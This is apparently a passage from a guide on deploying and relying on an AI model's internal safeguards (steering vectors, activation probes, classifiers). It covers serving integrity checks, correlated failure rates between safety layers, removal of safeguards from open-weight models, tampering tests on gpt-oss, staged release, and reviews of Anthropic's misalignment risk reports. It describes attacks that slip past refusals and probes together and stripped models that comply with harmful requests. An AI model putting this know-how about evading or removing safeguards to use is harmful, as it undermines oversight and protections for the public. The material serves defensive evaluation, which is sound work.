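| When | Check | Example of a failure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before start-up | Are the GPUs reserved for the company, with ECC and the IOMMU on? | ECC is off on one server | Keep that server out of service |
| At start-up | Does the attestation report match the approved software? | One server has an old GPU driver | Withhold the key to the weights until engineers update it |
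| Before loading | Do the model, vector, probe and settings match the signed manifest? | The threshold differs | Block loading and find out who changed it |
| Every few minutes | Does a fixed text give the stored output and probe score? | One server gives a different output | Remove it from service, reload the model and test again |
| Continuously | Are memory errors and resets at their usual level? | Corrected errors rise sharply | Move the work elsewhere and inspect the GPU |
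| Every day | Do answers through an ordinary customer account match those from a trusted copy? | One route gives different answers | Check whether that route skips the steering vector |

The fixed-text check requires software that gives exactly the same result each time. If the order of calculations varies with the number of users, the company has to run the test separately or allow for small differences.

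For the daily check, *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that also works when another firm runs an open-weight model. The customer asks for the most probable token at every step and replays the request on a trusted copy. Within 300 output tokens, the method distinguished a 4-bit version from the approved one with an AUROC above 0.999. The trusted copy needs the same steering as the service, and the requests should look like ordinary traffic so the provider can't treat them differently.

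A provider could also supply cryptographic evidence with its answers. *TensorCommitments* (2026) lets a customer audit selected layers and adds less than 1% to the provider's work on several recent models. It checks layers throughout the model because fingerprints of the last layer alone can miss small edits to the weights. If the weights are secret and the provider offers neither this evidence nor attestation, the customer can only repeat a stored set of requests and look for changes in the answers.

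## Decide how far to rely on the mechanism

Our company now has a tested model, a steering vector, a probe and a threshold, and it knows that each sometimes fails. It still has to decide how far to rely on them when choosing which services to offer. That depends largely on what other obstacles an attacker faces, so the decision is very different for a hosted model than for published weights.

### Put some checks outside the model

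Checks that must keep working after the internal safeguards fail belong outside the model. These include limits on each account's attempts, bans, logs, and a classifier that reads the finished answer as text. If the model works as an agent, ordinary software should decide which files it can delete and which payments it can make, because denying a permission blocks a harmful action that a steering vector would only make less likely.

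The engineers who tune the probe and the steering vector should not be able to switch off the outside checks. These checks need their own switch, their own release process and a different owner, such as the security team. During the eleven-month gap at Anthropic, the blocking and the logging looked like separate safeguards, but one flag disabled both. For every pair of safeguards, the company should check whether a single setting, update, supplier or person could disable both.

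Refusal training and a probe can fail together because both depend on the model's activations. If an attacker's wording makes a harmful request look harmless in the middle layers, the model may not refuse and the probe may not flag the request. A second probe on the same layer would probably add little protection, especially if it was trained on the same examples. A model update, or a bug in the code that collects activations, can disrupt both probes at once. Refusal and the probes don't always fail together, though. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, so a request may suppress one and leave the other readable. The company has to measure how much the failures overlap.

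### Measure how often two layers fail together

Suppose each of two layers misses a share m of attacks. The correlation ρ between their misses is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The share of attacks that gets past both is

both miss = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

If each layer misses 10% of attacks, m² is 1% and m(1 − m) is 9%. Two independent layers together miss 1% of attacks. With a correlation of 0.5 they miss 1% + 4.5% = 5.5%, and if they always fail together they miss 10%, so the second layer adds nothing. An attacker who makes 20 unrelated attempts has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once against independent layers and a 68% chance at a correlation of 0.5.

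Failures can be correlated even if the layers share no components, because some attacks are harder for any method to detect. Suppose each of two layers misses 1% of easy attacks and 19% of hard ones, half the attacks are hard, and the layers fail independently within each group. Each layer misses 10% of attacks overall, but together they miss 1.8%, rather than the 1% expected if their failures were fully independent. If attackers learn to send only hard attacks, the combined miss rate doubles to 3.6%.

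To estimate the correlation, the company needs both layers to score every attack, including those the other layer has already stopped. The logs of a probe cascade lack some of these scores, because the second classifier receives only what the probe has flagged. In the invented results below, testers made 1,000 attacks that got past the model's own refusals.

| | Text classifier catches | Text classifier misses | Total |
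|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe catches** | 840 | 40 | 880 |
| **Probe misses** | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| **Total** | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Independent layers would both miss 12% × 8% = 0.96%, or about 10 attacks, but these both missed 40. When the layers have different miss rates a and b, the correlation is

ρ = (both miss − ab) / √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

which gives (0.04 − 0.0096) / 0.088, or about 0.34. The same table gives a figure that is easier to use. The classifier misses 8% of all attacks but 33% of those that the probe misses, so it is a much weaker backup than its overall score suggests.

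If the 1,000 attacks were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate would run from 2.8% to 5.2%. Attacks are rarely independent, because testers reuse methods that work. If one method accounts for 30 of the 40 double misses, the company has found one serious weakness but still knows little about the general rate. It should count results by method as well as by attempt, and do so separately for each topic.

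The joint rate can also change which second layer is the better choice. Suppose the probe misses 10% of attacks. A second probe misses 8% on its own, and 7% of attacks get past both probes. A text classifier misses 20% on its own, but only 3% of attacks get past both it and the first probe. The company should choose the text classifier, although it is the weaker detector on its own. If either layer can block an answer, though, two layers that each mistakenly flag 0.1% of harmless requests will together block between 0.1% and 0.2% of them.

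The replay test of Reflection AI's probe gives a rough estimate of how correlated the probe's failures are with failures of the model's refusals. The probe missed about 7% of the recorded attacks that had beaten the model's refusals, and about the same share of harmful passages in its main test. Similar rates are what one would expect if refusal and the probe failed independently. But the two tests used different material, and the automated attacker had never faced the probe. Someone who attacks both at once will look for requests that beat both, so a correlation estimated from old attacks is probably too low. The live tests described earlier give a better estimate.

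Suppose that 100 harmful requests a day get past the model's refusals, all as skilful as the testers' attacks. At a joint miss rate of 4%, about four would succeed. The company might accept that for abusive messages, but for detailed help with chemical weapons, one success could be too many. Testing can hardly establish a low enough rate, because the company would need about 3,000 unrelated attacks without a single success to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. It would do better to limit that subject to customers whose identity and work it has checked, or to use a model that lacks the knowledge.

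### What counts of modified models show

After an open release, users can remove the checks outside the model, and the company can't force anyone to install a patch. It can forbid misuse in the licence, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that such terms are often hard to enforce. It cites an allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence.

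People routinely remove the safeguards from models and share the results. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, that in July the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored". Someone without the skill to remove safeguards can therefore download a model someone else has altered. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could do the work themselves, but that distributing such models on a mass scale is another matter.

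The count measures uploads rather than harm, and one model can appear many times in different sizes and formats. Some of the uploads may have hardly any users, or be too weak to help with anything dangerous. Uploaders choose the tags themselves, and one uploader found in tests that a model tagged this way still refused 7.5% of harmful requests. According to Özcan and colleagues, the platform already hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, so the tagged ones are probably about 3% of the total or less. But the count leaves out untagged altered models and copies kept elsewhere.

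A tag also doesn't show what people want the model for. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the Transformer article. Weidmann has an interest in that answer, but Woodward also accepts that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks. To settle the question, researchers would need to know who downloads these models, what they can do, and which real incidents involved them.

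Tests of ability are more informative. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found in September 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 marketed for cyberattacks, but other altered models from the same uploader stayed up.

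### Assume the safeguard is gone and measure what remains

OpenAI took this approach before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions: whether an adversary could fine-tune the larger model to the company's "High" danger level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could already get.

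Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train gpt-oss further but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they fine-tuned the model using OpenAI's own best training methods. On one biology test with written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to reply, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of 20%. A developer who tested only the released version would not have discovered this ability.

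The fine-tuned model was still weaker overall than OpenAI's hosted model o3 (see the section on tampering tests). In OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3 on one test by one point and did worse on the rest. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. In cybersecurity, no version of gpt-oss outscored o3, and none of the models could complete a simulated network attack without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" in either area. On the second question, OpenAI found that on most of the biology tests another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's score.

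OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models it compared with gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated their worst case and overestimated the risk that gpt-oss added. But Wallace and colleagues list other weaknesses that could have made gpt-oss look too safe: small training sets, simple tools, and the possibility that an attacker would restore the documents OpenAI had filtered out.

They also warn against judging a release only by what it adds. If every new model scores three points above the best open model before it, ten releases raise the score by 30 points, even though each looks like a small step. A developer therefore needs an absolute limit as well as a comparison, and has to repeat the test for every release. The GLM-5.3 result suggests how quickly a cybersecurity finding from August 2025 can go out of date.

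As discussed in the section on threat models, few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. Anthropic did broadly similar work on GLM-5.3, but only after the model's release, too late to affect the decision to release it.

### Staged release and the case for openness

Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access, in which a developer opens a model further as evidence of its safety accumulates. Our company could host the model first, then give the weights to a few research groups under contract, and then publish them. At each stage, it should write down in advance which results would stop it from moving to the next. Otherwise, it would release the model on a schedule regardless of the evidence. The main argument for this order is that the company can never withdraw the weights once it has published them.

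Developers can release hosted models in stages too. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5 invitation-only but offered Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights, to the public with broader classifiers, according to a commentary on the company's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

A company that releases a model in stages still needs tampering tests, because customers' use of a hosted model can reveal unexpected misuse but can't show what people will do with the weights. A research group can also leak its copy, and the delay protects little if an equally capable model is already public. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard to prevent one company from publishing what another considers too dangerous.

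The case for openness is strong for most models. Dombrowski and colleagues note that users can adapt open models to their own work and keep private data on their own machines. Casper and colleagues add that open models spread power more widely, and that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model near the frontier. Much of the knowledge about refusal directions, tampering defences and drifting thresholds also comes from models that outsiders could download. The economic evidence is more indirect. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but they found few studies of advanced open models themselves.

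These benefits conflict with safety mainly when the model would be dangerous without its safeguards. Otherwise, the company has little reason to withhold the weights. When the model would be dangerous, releasing the weights could cause severe and permanent harm, while a delay would make users wait some months for them and use a hosted service in the meantime. 何 reports that Andrew Arditi, whose team found the refusal direction, wants researchers to look for a middle course that lets people customise a model without removing nearly all its restrictions. The training methods described earlier don't yet make this possible for severe dangers if the safeguards are in weights that anyone can change.

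### Put the argument in writing

A *safety argument* is a document that sets out what a developer claims about a system's safety and how the evidence supports those claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is a long example. Its section on misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, starts with a threat model and definitions. It then presents eight numbered claims, including that the threat modelling itself is sufficient, followed by limitations, matters outside its scope and an overall assessment of the risk.

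Our company can use the same structure in a few pages. Each claim needs evidence and a result that would prove it wrong:

| Claim about the hosted model | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Every server runs the approved model and settings | Signatures and fixed-text checks | A mismatch on any server |
| Fewer than 6% of attacks that beat refusal also get past the probe and the text classifier | Tests of the live service by people who adapt | A higher rate in the next round, or one method that reliably beats both |
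| The whole system flags at most 0.1% of harmless requests | Stored prompts from every kind of traffic | A higher rate after an update |
| A stolen copy would add little danger | Tests with the safeguards removed | A better fine-tuning method that brings out more ability |

Claims that rest on the same evidence can fail together. If one faulty grader marked all the tests, the second and fourth claims would both lose their support, so the document should state which claims share evidence. It should also give an expiry date, list the changes that would reopen the decision, and name the person who accepts the remaining risk. That person should not be the engineer who built the mechanism.

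Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, examined Anthropic's argument about misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This matters to anyone who relies on safeguards, because a conclusion that depends on limited abilities may not hold for the next, more capable model. A safety argument should therefore identify the claim it depends on most.

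The terms of a review affect how far readers can rely on it. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a reviewer with only the published text would have been too optimistic. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

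Reviewers can also accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's February report, which claimed there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. The evidence included a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and Anthropic's summary had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion because later evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it.

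For the August report, METR had much more access to confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can check little of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up its competitors.

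Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's social ties to AI companies would disqualify an accountant from auditing them. METR discloses that some of its staff have such ties. The published criticism is evidence that METR's reviewers can disagree with Anthropic, but a review is weaker if the company can veto it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies rarely make structured claims that an outsider could verify or refute. Our company can avoid that problem by putting numbers in its claims, as in the table above. It should also let its reviewer see the failed tests and publish the terms of the review with the result.

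### The decision

The company can now match its evidence to a decision. A "stripped model" is a copy of the model whose safeguards testers have removed as thoroughly as they can.

| Situation | Decision | How far to rely on the internal mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, and the joint miss rate is within the company's limit even at the top of its confidence interval | Deploy, and repeat the tests after every update | As one layer among several |
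| Hosted, but nobody has measured how often the layers fail together | Delay, or launch only for uses where a failure would do little harm | Count safeguards that read the same activations as one layer |
| Hosted, and a single success could cause severe harm | Limit the subject to verified customers, or use a model without the knowledge | Never as the only barrier |
| Hosted, with fine-tuning for customers | Test every copy before anyone uses it | Not at all in an untested copy |
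| Open release, and nobody has tested a stripped model | Keep the weights private until somebody has | Not at all against deliberate misuse |
| Open release, and the stripped model is well below the danger limit and adds little to existing open models | Publish | Only to help honest users avoid accidents |
| Open release, and the stripped model is near the limit or clearly ahead of existing open models | Release in stages, and repeat the test with newer methods before each stage | Only while the company hosts the model |
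| Open release, and the stripped model exceeds the limit | Keep the weights private, and decide separately whether to host the model | Not as a reason to publish |
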